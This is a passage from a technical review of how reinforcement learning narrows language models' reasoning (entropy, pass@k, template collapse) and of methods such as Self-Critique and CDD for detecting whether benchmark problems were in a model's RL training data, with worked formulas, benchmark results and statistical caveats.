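A further experiment restricted reinforcement learning to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. On AIME 2025, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 11.0 points higher than when trained on all tokens. A 14-billion one scored 4.8 points higher, and an 8-billion one scored about the same. Training on the other 80% of tokens worked badly. Ordinary RLVR hardly changed which positions had the highest entropy in the 14-billion model; about 87% were the same as in the base model.

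A probe that averages entropy over a whole answer can miss the loss of a choice between methods, because a single token barely affects the average. In a 1,000-token answer where 200 tokens have an average entropy of 1.0 and the rest average 0.02, the overall average is 0.216. Suppose that at one of those 200 tokens the model chooses between two methods with equal probability, giving an entropy of 0.69. If training makes the model always choose the same method, the entropy at that token drops to zero, but the overall average falls by less than 0.001.

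High entropy does not reliably mark such choices. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites later work finding that most high-entropy tokens are unrelated to planning. For example, entropy can be high because "thus" and "so" are about equally likely, even when only one mathematical step is likely to follow. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) argues that neither entropy nor the probability of the sampled token is enough to decide which tokens to train on. It combines them by comparing the token's log-probability with the average at its position, much as Min-K%++ does for membership inference.

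### One attempt and many attempts

If reinforcement learning removes alternatives, a trained model should do better than its base model on one attempt but gain less from extra attempts. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

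Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first. Average pass@256 has therefore fallen from 99.7% to 50%.

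*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5 and Llama models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when k, the number of attempts, was small, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

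A base model could get this advantage from lucky guesses, since over many attempts it may reach the right number through incorrect reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. Each model had solved 25 such problems. At least one line of reasoning was correct for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. Some of the base model's successes may still come from recall, since Qwen2.5 had probably been trained on MATH-500, but that would not easily explain the same pattern in Llama.

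Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more often without adding new ones. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) support a weaker version of this claim in *The Invisible Leash?*. They compared trained models with their starting checkpoints on each question, using up to 16,384 attempts. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, both versions solved 2,388 questions, only the trained version solved 48, and only the starting version solved 175. Even with so many attempts, a version may solve or miss a hard question by chance, but chance alone would not produce such an uneven split.

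The trained model did solve some new questions, and it became far more reliable on others. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised its accuracy on one attempt from 12% to 96%, although the model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts both before and after training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with SFT and DAPO separately. On Minerva, the DAPO version scored higher than the SFT version with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but much lower with 256 (55.2% against 66.9%).

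*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every improvement in pass@1 lowers pass@k, while *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. At moderate k, pass@k need not fall. In Jin and colleagues' runs with one update per batch, pass@64 on mathematics rose from 68.4% to 74.4%. A falling pass@k suggests that the model has lost routes to an answer, which is closer to rigidity than to memorisation, but the loss is visible only when k is large.

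### Low entropy on problems outside the training data

Tao and colleagues' definition of policy collapse allows for a narrow reasoning path on problems the model never saw in reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues give further evidence that training on one set of problems narrows a model elsewhere. They trained a model only on mathematics, then measured its entropy over the words of the questions in AIME 2024 and in IF-Eval, a test of instruction following. Entropy fell on both, though less on IF-Eval.

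On IF-Eval, with one update per batch, average accuracy rose from 22.7% to 30.2%, but the share of questions the model got right at least once in 64 attempts fell from 80.5% to 72.9%. On a programming test, that share rose slightly.

Low entropy on a test problem is therefore not evidence that the problem was in the reinforcement learning data. An auditor also cannot use the larger entropy drop on AIME to identify which mathematics problems were in that data, because the drop only distinguishes mathematics from other subjects.

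Entropy also depends on settings unrelated to any particular problem. When Jin and colleagues cut the training set from about 17,000 problems to 616, final entropy fell from 0.12 to below 0.03. Petrenko et al. (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that even numerical precision has a significant effect. Lower entropy in one model than in another may therefore reflect such settings rather than memorisation.

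### Uncertain wording and settled answers

A model can become less certain about its next token and more certain about its final answer. To measure the second, researchers sample many responses, extract the final answers and compute

$$H_{\text{answer}} = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of responses that end in answer j. If eight responses give 7 five times, 8 twice and 6 once, the answer entropy is 0.90. If seven of them give 7 and one gives 8, it is 0.38. The calculation ignores the working, so eight very different derivations of the same number have an answer entropy of zero.

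Wu, Xuan and colleagues sampled 32 responses per problem on mathematics benchmarks and computed both kinds of entropy. Answer entropy fell after RLVR in every comparison, but token entropy rose in some models and fell in others:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, before RLVR | 54.5 | 0.44 | 1.30 |
| ProRL, after RLVR | 65.4 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B, before RLVR | 43.0 | 0.18 | 1.61 |
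| DAPO-32B, after RLVR | 61.3 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

An auditor who looked only at token entropy would conclude that RLVR had made both models more varied. The ranking of two models can also depend on whether token entropy or answer entropy is measured. On all five benchmarks, Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B (0.16 against 0.23) but slightly higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50).

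Answer entropy does not measure rigidity, however, because on a problem with one right answer it should fall as the model improves, whatever methods the model uses. The relevant quantity is the variety of methods, which can fall while token entropy rises. In an example from *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27, while the entropy over strategies falls from 2.77 to 2.14. The model uses fewer strategies but words each one in more ways. Measuring the variety of methods directly requires comparing the structure of the sampled solutions.

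### Templates that ignore the question

Entropy and answer variety describe the responses to one question at a time, so they do not show whether the reasoning changes when the question does. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied models trained as agents, mostly on multi-turn tasks such as solving a grid puzzle or shopping on a website. They found models whose reasoning varied between responses to the same input but drew on the same stock of phrases whatever the input was. They call this template collapse.

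A small example shows why entropy does not detect it. Two models are asked, equally often, how many divisors 24 has and what the first 24 odd numbers add up to. Each model has two equally likely ways to reason about each question.

| | Divisors of 24 | Sum of odd numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | "Factorise 24" or "List the divisors" | "Use a formula" or "Pair the terms" |
| Model B | "Go step by step" or "Break it down" | "Go step by step" or "Break it down" |

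Each model chooses between two equally likely options on either question, so the entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.69 in all four cases. Both models therefore have the same average entropy, but only Model A's output depends on the question.

The difference appears when the responses to both questions go into one pool. Model A's pool has four equally likely responses and an entropy of log 4 ≈ 1.39. Model B's pool still has two and an entropy of 0.69. Writing X for the question and Z for the reasoning, the general relation is

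$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

H(Z) is the entropy of the pool, and H(Z | X) is the average entropy for a known question. Their difference is the mutual information, I(X;Z), which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the question it came from. For Model A it is 1.39 − 0.69 = 0.69 (exactly log 2, since the figures shown are rounded), and for Model B it is zero.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for long texts, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate them from the responses sampled during training:

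1. Take P questions and G reasoning texts for each.
2. Compute the log-probability of every text under its own question and under each of the other questions.
3. Guess that each text came from the question under which it is most likely. The share of correct guesses is the retrieval accuracy.
4. For a finer measure, take the text's log-probability under its own question and subtract the log of its average probability over all P questions. Divide by the text's length, then average over the texts.

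In the example, "Factorise 24" has probability 0.5 under the first question and zero under the second. The guess is therefore right, and the difference before dividing by length is log 0.5 − log 0.25 = 0.69. "Go step by step" has probability 0.5 under both questions, so the guess has a 50% chance of being right and the difference is zero. With P questions, a model whose output doesn't depend on its input scores 1/P, which is 1.56% for 64 questions.

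In the main experiments, Wang, Gui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to 400 rounds. Without any countermeasure, retrieval accuracy began to fall before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best version of the mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. A correlation of 0.39 is modest, so the measure is more useful as a warning than as a predictor of performance.

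A low score is also stronger evidence than a high one, because reasoning that copies the number 24 from its question and then follows a fixed template would still be easy to match to that question, and so would score well.

Wang, Gui and colleagues trace template collapse to questions on which all the sampled answers earn similar rewards. The advantages on these questions are close to zero, so the reward has little effect on the update. The KL penalty and any entropy bonus still act with about the same strength on every question. When they dominate the update, the model's reasoning can lose its connection to the input while its wording stays varied, so a bonus that prevents entropy collapse can hide template collapse.

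They tested this explanation by sorting the questions into four groups by how much the rewards varied, and training a separate model on each group. Task success and mutual information both fell steadily from the group with the most varied rewards to the group with the least. Dropping the questions with the least varied rewards also helped in ordinary training. With PPO, success on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks rose from 67.6% to 74.5%. With GRPO, however, performance fell on one of the four tasks.

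Under the same framework, low entropy is not necessarily a fault. A model with low entropy and high mutual information writes almost the same solution each time it answers a given question, but different solutions to different questions. This may be what a user wants on routine problems.

### Text that has stopped making sense

Entropy does not measure the quality of the text. A model stuck in a loop, repeating one line of code or one sentence, soon gives almost all the probability to a single next token at each step, so its entropy approaches zero. Entropy can be just as low when a model does routine algebra or recites a solution from memory. Any reward for confidence alone would therefore favour the loop as much as the correct solution.

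Low entropy is also a weak guide to whether an answer is right. Before GRPO training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap between them, and that training the model to have even lower entropy narrowed the gap further.

Very high entropy can be just as uninformative. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares answers to AIME 2025 problems before and after a training run in which entropy grew out of control, and the later answers are meaningless. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, describes a milder case in which entropy stayed high but accuracy rose and fell with no clear trend.

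## Asking for a second solution and comparing entropy

The entropy of a single answer does not separate members from non-members, so Tao and colleagues (October 2025, later published at ICLR 2026) make the model attempt each problem twice. Their method, Self-Critique, shows the model its first answer, asks for a different one, and compares the entropy along the two answers. They hypothesise that a model has more trouble leaving a line of reasoning if training rewarded that reasoning on the same problem.

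Self-Critique uses rigidity as evidence that a model saw a problem in training. If a model cannot find a second approach to a problem it never trained on, the method will wrongly report contamination, though it may still have correctly detected rigidity.

### How Self-Critique works

The test needs two answers and the model's next-token probabilities for each.

1. Give the model the problem in its usual chat format. The model writes an answer by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token, so chance plays no part.
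2. Compute the token-level entropy at each position. This gives a sequence E₁ with one number per token.
3. Give the model the problem again, followed by its first answer and an instruction. The instruction presents the text as a possible answer that may or may not be correct, and asks for a different line of reasoning or an alternative solution. The model writes a second answer, again by greedy decoding.
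4. Compute the entropy sequence E₂ for the second answer.
5. Add zeros to the end of the shorter sequence until both have the same length, and compute their cosine similarity.
6. Multiply the result by the length of the shorter answer divided by the length of the longer one.

Despite the name, the instruction does not ask the model to criticise anything. In symbols, the score for a problem q is

$$\text{Score}(q) = \frac{\tilde{E}_1 \cdot \tilde{E}_2}{\lVert \tilde{E}_1 \rVert\,\lVert \tilde{E}_2 \rVert} \times \frac{\min(|E_1|, |E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|, |E_2|)}.$$

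The tildes mark the sequences after padding, and |E| is the number of tokens in an answer. The dot in the numerator means multiplying the sequences position by position and adding up the products. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of a sequence's squared values. Entropy is never negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1. A higher score counts as stronger evidence that the problem was in the reinforcement learning data.

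Two unrealistically short answers might have E₁ = (0.1, 1.2, 0, 0.8) and E₂ = (0, 1.0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3). Padding E₁ with a zero gives (0.1, 1.2, 0, 0.8, 0). The dot product is 1.20 + 0.48 = 1.68, and the norms are √2.09 = 1.446 and √1.46 = 1.208, so the cosine similarity is 1.68/(1.446 × 1.208) = 0.96. The length ratio is 4/5, so the score is 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.77.

The cosine is high because the model was uncertain at the second and fourth tokens of both answers. The score is below 1 mostly because of the length ratio, which Tao and colleagues include because they regard an answer's length as part of how the model reasons. If one answer is twice as long as the other, the score cannot exceed 0.5, however similar the answers are otherwise.

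### What the score depends on

Suppose the second answer repeats the first with one extra token at the start, which has an entropy of zero. E₂ is then (0, 0.1, 1.2, 0, 0.8). Both sequences are above zero only at the second position, which contributes 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12. The cosine falls to 0.12/2.09 = 0.06 and the score to 0.05, which is close to the minimum even though the model has repeated its whole solution.

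This sensitivity to alignment is an inference from the formula, not something Tao and colleagues found. It probably matters in practice, because a second answer can easily open with a new phrase such as "Another way to see this", and the formula then pairs every later token with the wrong one.

*HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which proposes a method for reinforcement learning with few training problems, also compares entropy sequences, but one of its measures first stretches them to a common length by interpolation. Stretching E₁ from four values to five gives (0.10, 0.93, 0.60, 0.20, 0.80). Its cosine similarity with the shifted sequence is 0.73, compared with 0.06 after zero-padding. However, interpolation stretches the whole sequence evenly, so a phrase inserted at the start of a long answer would still leave much of the text misaligned.

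When the uncertain tokens in two sequences don't line up, the cosine depends mainly on how common those tokens are. If 20% of the tokens in each of two long answers have an entropy of 1, at unrelated positions, and the rest have an entropy of 0, about 4% of positions have a 1 in both answers, so the cosine is about 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. If only 5% of the tokens are uncertain, it is about 0.05. A stronger entropy collapse could therefore lower the score, but the test relies on collapse raising it. Scoring the cosine and the length ratio separately would help to show which of them distinguishes members from non-members.

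The model has its first answer in the prompt when it writes the second, so any passage it copies is easy to predict and will usually have very low entropy. If it copies half of the solution and rewrites the other half, the cosine depends mostly on the rewritten half. The score also does not compare the mathematics directly. Two different methods can have uncertain tokens in similar places, and rewording a solution can move its uncertain tokens even when the method stays the same.

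The score can still work as a detector, because a detector only has to rank members above non-members on average. But a high or low score on one problem is weak evidence about whether the model changed its method.

### The RL-MIA benchmark

To test this kind of detector, researchers need models whose reinforcement learning data they know. Tao and colleagues built a benchmark for this called RL-MIA (reinforcement learning membership inference attack). They added known test problems to a training set, ran reinforcement learning on it, and kept similar problems out of the set to serve as non-members.

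| Source | Other training problems | Members added | Times each member appears | Problems tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | about 46,000, shared with AIME 2025 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| AIME 2025 | about 46,000, shared with AIME 2024 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Knights and Knaves | 950 | 50 | 3 | 100 |
| SAT | 450 | 50 | 3 | 100 |
| GSM8K | 7,473 | 659 | 4 | 1,319 |

The members and non-members in each set come from the same contest, benchmark or kind of puzzle, which removes the difference in dates that inflated detectors' scores on WikiMIA. The logic puzzles are also synthetic, so the model should not have seen them in pre-training. They are a demanding test because the model trains on hundreds of other puzzles of the same type, and any general narrowing on that type affects the non-members too.

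The model had little exposure to each member. It wrote eight answers for each problem in a batch, which came to only 16 answers per AIME member over the whole run. Contest problems are hard for models of this size, and under GRPO a group of eight wrong answers has zero advantage, so some of the 15 members may have hardly influenced the model. However, the runs had no KL penalty and only a small entropy bonus.

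Tao and colleagues compared Self-Critique with five older detectors: perplexity, Min-K%, Min-K%++, Recall and CDD, which samples many answers to a problem and measures how much their text differs. They adapted the detectors built for pre-training data to score the model's own responses instead of the problem text, reasoning that reinforcement learning changes the responses. This gives the older methods a fairer chance than scoring published solutions would.

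They also built two entropy-based variants of existing probes. Entropy-Temp samples answers at random, as CDD does, but compares their entropy instead of their text. Entropy-Noise prepends unrelated text from outside the training data to the problem, as Recall does, but uses entropy instead of likelihood. These variants help separate the effect of measuring entropy from the effect of asking for a second solution.

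### Results on two main models

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The figures are AUCs:

| Model and detector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights and Knaves | SAT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, perplexity | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, Recall | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
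| Qwen, Entropy-Temp | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Qwen, Entropy-Noise | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, Self-Critique | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek, perplexity | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek, Recall | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek, Entropy-Temp | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek, Entropy-Noise | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
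| DeepSeek, Self-Critique | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Self-Critique has the highest average AUC on both models. Tao and colleagues report a relative gain of 19% over the best older detector on each. The absolute gain in AUC is 0.11 on Qwen and 0.10 on DeepSeek. The four rounded Qwen figures average 0.69, slightly less than the reported 0.70.

Both entropy variants beat this method on SAT with Qwen, and Entropy-Noise also beats it on AIME 2025 with DeepSeek. But Entropy-Noise is erratic, falling from 0.77 on SAT with Qwen to 0.45 on SAT with DeepSeek. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the random prefix, which some models can ignore but which makes others unstable. They argue that an instruction that makes sense in context puts the model in a more predictable state.

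Measuring entropy also seems to help without the second solution. On Qwen, Entropy-Temp averages 0.56 against 0.51 for CDD, and Entropy-Noise averages 0.62 against 0.59 for Recall. On DeepSeek, the gains are 0.02 and 0.01, too small to mean much on test sets of this size.

An AUC of 0.72 is still far too low to support an accusation against a developer. If member and non-member scores were normally distributed with equal variance, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members would catch only about 21% of members.

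Tao and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of flagged problems that are members with the share of members that the detector flags. They compute it at the cut-off where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most. On a test set where half the problems are members, flagging every problem gives an F1 of 0.67. With Qwen, Self-Critique reached 0.76 on AIME 2025 but only 0.69 on the other three sets. With DeepSeek, it scored 0.60 on Knights and Knaves and 0.66 on SAT, both lower than the score from flagging every problem.

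### Other models and training algorithms

Self-Critique did best on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, with an AUC of 0.76 on AIME 2024 and 0.72 on AIME 2025. The average of 0.74 is 30% above the best older detector, the largest improvement Tao and colleagues report. They have no logic puzzle results for this model because they could not train it stably on the puzzles. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they tested only on the logic puzzles, Self-Critique scored 0.61 on Knights and Knaves and 0.62 on SAT, while Recall scored 0.53 and 0.55.

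The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made little difference. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Knights and Knaves in three separate ways:

| Detector | PPO | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Recall | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Entropy-Temp | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Entropy-Noise | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Self-Critique | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

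Self-Critique's AUC is only 0.01 lower under DAPO than under GRPO. DAPO's higher upper clipping limit protects unlikely tokens, which might have been expected to weaken the signal, but there is no sign in these runs that it makes exposure harder to detect. There is also little reason in these runs to prefer Self-Critique to Entropy-Temp, since their AUCs were within 0.01 of each other under both GRPO and DAPO.

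Tao and colleagues also tested models trained without verifiable rewards. These were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of judgements about which of several chat responses is better. Across four training methods, the AUC of Self-Critique ranged from 0.62 to 0.70, and that of Recall from 0.56 to 0.60. They suggest that policy collapse is a general feature of this kind of training, but the AUCs alone are not enough to establish this. One of the four methods, direct preference optimisation, uses fixed pairs of better and worse responses, so it could make a model's answers similar by teaching it particular texts.

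### Why the model sees its first answer

A simpler probe would leave out the first answer and ask only for an unusual solution. Tao and colleagues tried this by telling the model to use a technique it would normally avoid or a deliberately unconventional line of reasoning. Detection fell to about chance on both main models.

They attribute the failure to the lack of a fixed point of comparison. An instruction to be unconventional leaves the second answer almost unconstrained, and models follow such instructions unreliably. Answers to both members and non-members therefore vary widely, and their entropy sequences have little in common. Reinforcement learning also narrows the model's reasoning on unseen problems, so the probe compares two more or less arbitrary paths. When the first answer is in the prompt, the test measures how far the model departs from that path.

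Another possible explanation is that the shown answer gives the model text to copy, and a model may copy more from a solution that resembles what it learned to write. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it removed the first answer and changed the wording of the instruction at the same time. A useful control would be to show the model a correct solution that another model wrote. If the signal comes from the model's own rewarded path, the gap between members and non-members should shrink with this control.

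The exact wording of the usual instruction matters less. Tao and colleagues wrote five paraphrases and repeated the test on Qwen. Across the original and the paraphrases, the AUC ranged from 0.70 to 0.76 on AIME 2025 (mean 0.72) and from 0.63 to 0.70 on Knights and Knaves (mean 0.66). AIME 2025 had only 15 members and 15 non-members, so its range reflects a difference of only 14 correctly ranked pairs out of 225 (157 with the worst wording and 171 with the best).

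Randomness in the answers weakens the test. The researchers tried greedy decoding for both answers, greedy decoding for the first and sampling for the second, and sampling for both, at several temperatures. Greedy decoding for both worked best. Sampling adds differences between the two answers that are unrelated to training, which can't be averaged out with only one pair of answers.

### Using only the most likely tokens

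Computing exact entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but many commercial interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Tao and colleagues therefore computed entropy from the top K tokens at each position, with K set to 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50. The AUC on Qwen barely changed across the five settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.005 on AIME 2025 and 0.006 on Knights and Knaves.

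They point out that a few tokens usually hold most of the probability, so the rest add little to the entropy. Suppose five tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The full entropy is 1.24, and the three largest terms add up to 0.94, about a quarter less. Using cosine similarity probably helps as well, because multiplying a whole sequence by a constant doesn't change the cosine. If the entropy were reduced by the same fraction at every position, the cosine would stay the same.

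An auditor can therefore run Self-Critique through an interface that returns three or five token probabilities per position, but not through one that returns only text.

### How certain the results are

An AUC from 30 problems is a rough estimate. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, worked out how rough for studies of medical images, where the task is to rank scans of diseased patients above scans of healthy ones. For an AUC of A from m members and n non-members, the standard error is

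$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}.$$

Q₁ is the chance that two random members both score above one random non-member, and Q₂ is the chance that one random member scores above two random non-members. Hanley and McNeil recommend the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). These are exact for one shape of score distribution, but the standard error changes little for the other shapes they tried.

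For Self-Critique on either AIME set with Qwen, A = 0.72 and m = n = 15, which gives Q₁ = 0.563, Q₂ = 0.603 and a standard error of 0.094. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 0.54 to 0.90, so the detector could be barely better than guessing or very good. For DeepSeek on AIME 2025, where the AUC was 0.61, the interval runs from 0.41 to 0.81, which includes 0.5, the AUC of guessing. Halving the width of such an interval takes four times as many problems, and AIME has only 30 a year.

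The logic sets are larger and give narrower intervals. Tao and colleagues estimated them for SAT with a bootstrap, which draws a new test set from the original problems, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the AUC. They did this 1,000 times:

| Detector on SAT | Qwen, AUC and 95% interval | DeepSeek, AUC and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.50 (0.38–0.63) | 0.64 (0.52–0.75) |
| Min-K%++ | 0.31 (0.21–0.42) | 0.49 (0.38–0.61) |
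| Recall | 0.62 (0.51–0.72) | 0.62 (0.50–0.74) |
| Entropy-Noise | 0.77 (0.67–0.86) | 0.45 (0.33–0.56) |
| Self-Critique | 0.67 (0.56–0.76) | 0.67 (0.55–0.77) |

The intervals for Self-Critique exclude 0.5 on both models, and the Hanley–McNeil formula gives nearly the same range, 0.56 to 0.78. Tao and colleagues' claim that these intervals consistently surpass those of the likelihood-based methods is too strong. On DeepSeek, the interval for perplexity is 0.52 to 0.75, which overlaps almost completely with Self-Critique's.

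Min-K%++ has an AUC of 0.31 on Qwen, which is reliably worse than guessing. Reversing the detector would give 0.69, slightly better than Self-Critique. Likelihood therefore carries some information about exposure on Qwen, but in the opposite direction to the usual rule that a higher score suggests a member. This signal disappears on DeepSeek. An auditor without labelled members could not know which direction to use.

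The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. A second training run on the same data could produce a model with a different AUC, and resampling the problems from one run does not measure that variation.

The main reason to believe there is a signal is that all eight AUCs on the two main models are above 0.6. If Self-Critique were guessing and the tests were independent, all eight would exceed 0.5 only once in 256 times. The tests are not fully independent, since both models face the same problems. Later work has tried the method on other models. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a baseline on released models. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of only 0.43 to 0.54 for it on the two kinds of logic puzzle.

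### Separating pre-training from reinforcement learning

An older public problem may have been in the pre-training data, the reinforcement learning data, or both. A model that learned one solution in pre-training might keep returning to it whether or not reinforcement learning included the problem. Self-Critique would then give high scores to both members and non-members.

Tao and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, which many researchers believe leaked into pre-training data. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with PPO on a training set to which they had added 659 of the 1,319 test problems, each appearing four times. The task was to separate those 659 from the other 660, even though pre-training may have covered both groups.

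Next, they used perplexity to rank all the problems by how likely each was to have been in the pre-training data. They kept only the problems with the weakest signs of earlier exposure and measured the AUC of Self-Critique on those. As a control, they measured the AUC on random subsets of the same size.

| Share of problems kept | Self-Critique, weakest pre-training signal | Self-Critique, random subset | Perplexity |
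|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On the full set, Self-Critique has an AUC of 0.59, with a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.62 by the Hanley–McNeil formula. This is its most precise result, and it shows a real but small effect. On the 10% of problems with the weakest pre-training signal, about 132 problems, the AUC rises to 0.88. If about half of these are members, the interval is 0.82 to 0.94. The small size of this subset cannot alone explain so large a rise.

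The paper describes the selected problems as those with the lowest perplexity scores. Low perplexity usually indicates exposure, so "score" presumably means a detector score that increases with suspected exposure.

Tao and colleagues conclude that a pre-training signal hides the effect of reinforcement learning, and that removing the affected problems reveals it. Difficulty could also explain the result. Problems that the model predicts poorly may also be ones that it solved only sometimes, and reinforcement learning changes a model most on such problems. The AUC could then rise on this subset even if the pre-training data contained none of GSM8K. Grouping the problems by the model's success rate before reinforcement learning would test this.

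The AUC on a random 30% of the problems, about 400 of them, is also oddly low. It should usually fall within about 0.05 of the AUC for the full set, but the reported value is 0.10 lower, at 0.49. The figures may therefore be noisier than the number of problems suggests.

The same pattern does not appear on AIME either. If earlier exposure hides the signal, Self-Critique should do worse on the 2024 contest, which may have been in the pre-training data, than on the 2025 one. It scored 0.72 on both years with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and did slightly better on 2024 with the other two models. With only 15 members in each set, these differences are too uncertain to be strong evidence against the explanation.

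### Using the method in an audit

Self-Critique requires little compute for a test that makes the model generate new text. It needs two answers per problem, while CDD typically needs about 50. Perplexity requires less, since it takes a single pass over existing text, but its average AUC on the two main models was 0.51 and 0.53.

The score has no natural cut-off. A value of 0.4 might be high for one model and low for another, depending on how long and how varied their answers are. An auditor therefore needs, for comparison, problems known to be new to the model and similar to the suspect ones in subject and difficulty. New contest problems can work, although differences in difficulty between years could then look like contamination.

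With such a reference group, the auditor can test whether a benchmark as a whole was in the training data, which is easier than judging each problem. At an AUC of 0.72, the formula from Shihab and colleagues implies that the auditor would detect exposure in a 30-problem benchmark 80% of the time if about 55% of its problems were in the training data. For a 500-problem benchmark, about 13% would be enough. These figures assume that the scores are normally distributed and that the AUC of 0.72 is accurate.

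Tao and colleagues name two main limits. Their experiments concentrate on mathematics and logic, and policy collapse may look different in programming, where a task often has many valid solutions. Their models also have no more than about 8 billion parameters, and they leave open how memorisation and policy collapse develop in much larger ones. Answer length may also matter, because longer answers give the two entropy sequences more opportunity to become misaligned. In training, the two main models could write at most 4,096 and 3,072 tokens per answer, and many reasoning models now write far more.

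## Sampling many answers and measuring how alike they are

Self-Critique compares two answers to a problem and needs the model's token probabilities. Other probes sample dozens of answers and compare only their text, so they also work when the model's interface returns only text. They treat unusually similar answers as a sign that the problem was in the training data.

### CDD and the single peak

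Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced an early probe of this kind, CDD (contamination detection via output distribution), in *Generalization or Memorization*. They designed it for models trained on benchmark problems and their solutions. They argue that such a model keeps returning to the memorised solution even when it picks its tokens partly at random.

1. The model writes one answer by greedy decoding. This stands in for the memorised solution, which the auditor may not have.
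2. The model writes about 50 more answers by random sampling.
3. The auditor cuts every answer to 100 tokens and counts the edits needed to turn each sampled answer into the greedy one. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.
4. The "peakedness" is the share of sampled answers within 5 edits of the greedy one (5% of the maximum length).
5. If the peakedness is above 0.01, CDD flags the problem. With 50 samples, one close answer gives 0.02, which is enough.

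On models that Dong and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, CDD had an AUC of 0.76 for programming problems and 0.85 for GSM8K.

*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) later found that this success depends on verbatim memorisation. Sela fine-tuned small models on GSM8K problems. When the largest model, with 410 million parameters, was trained on each test problem ten times per pass through the data, CDD classified 96% of problems correctly. When it was trained on each problem once per pass, CDD classified 50% correctly, no better than guessing, while perplexity classified them all correctly. The model had learned from the problems, but its sampled answers to each one still varied.

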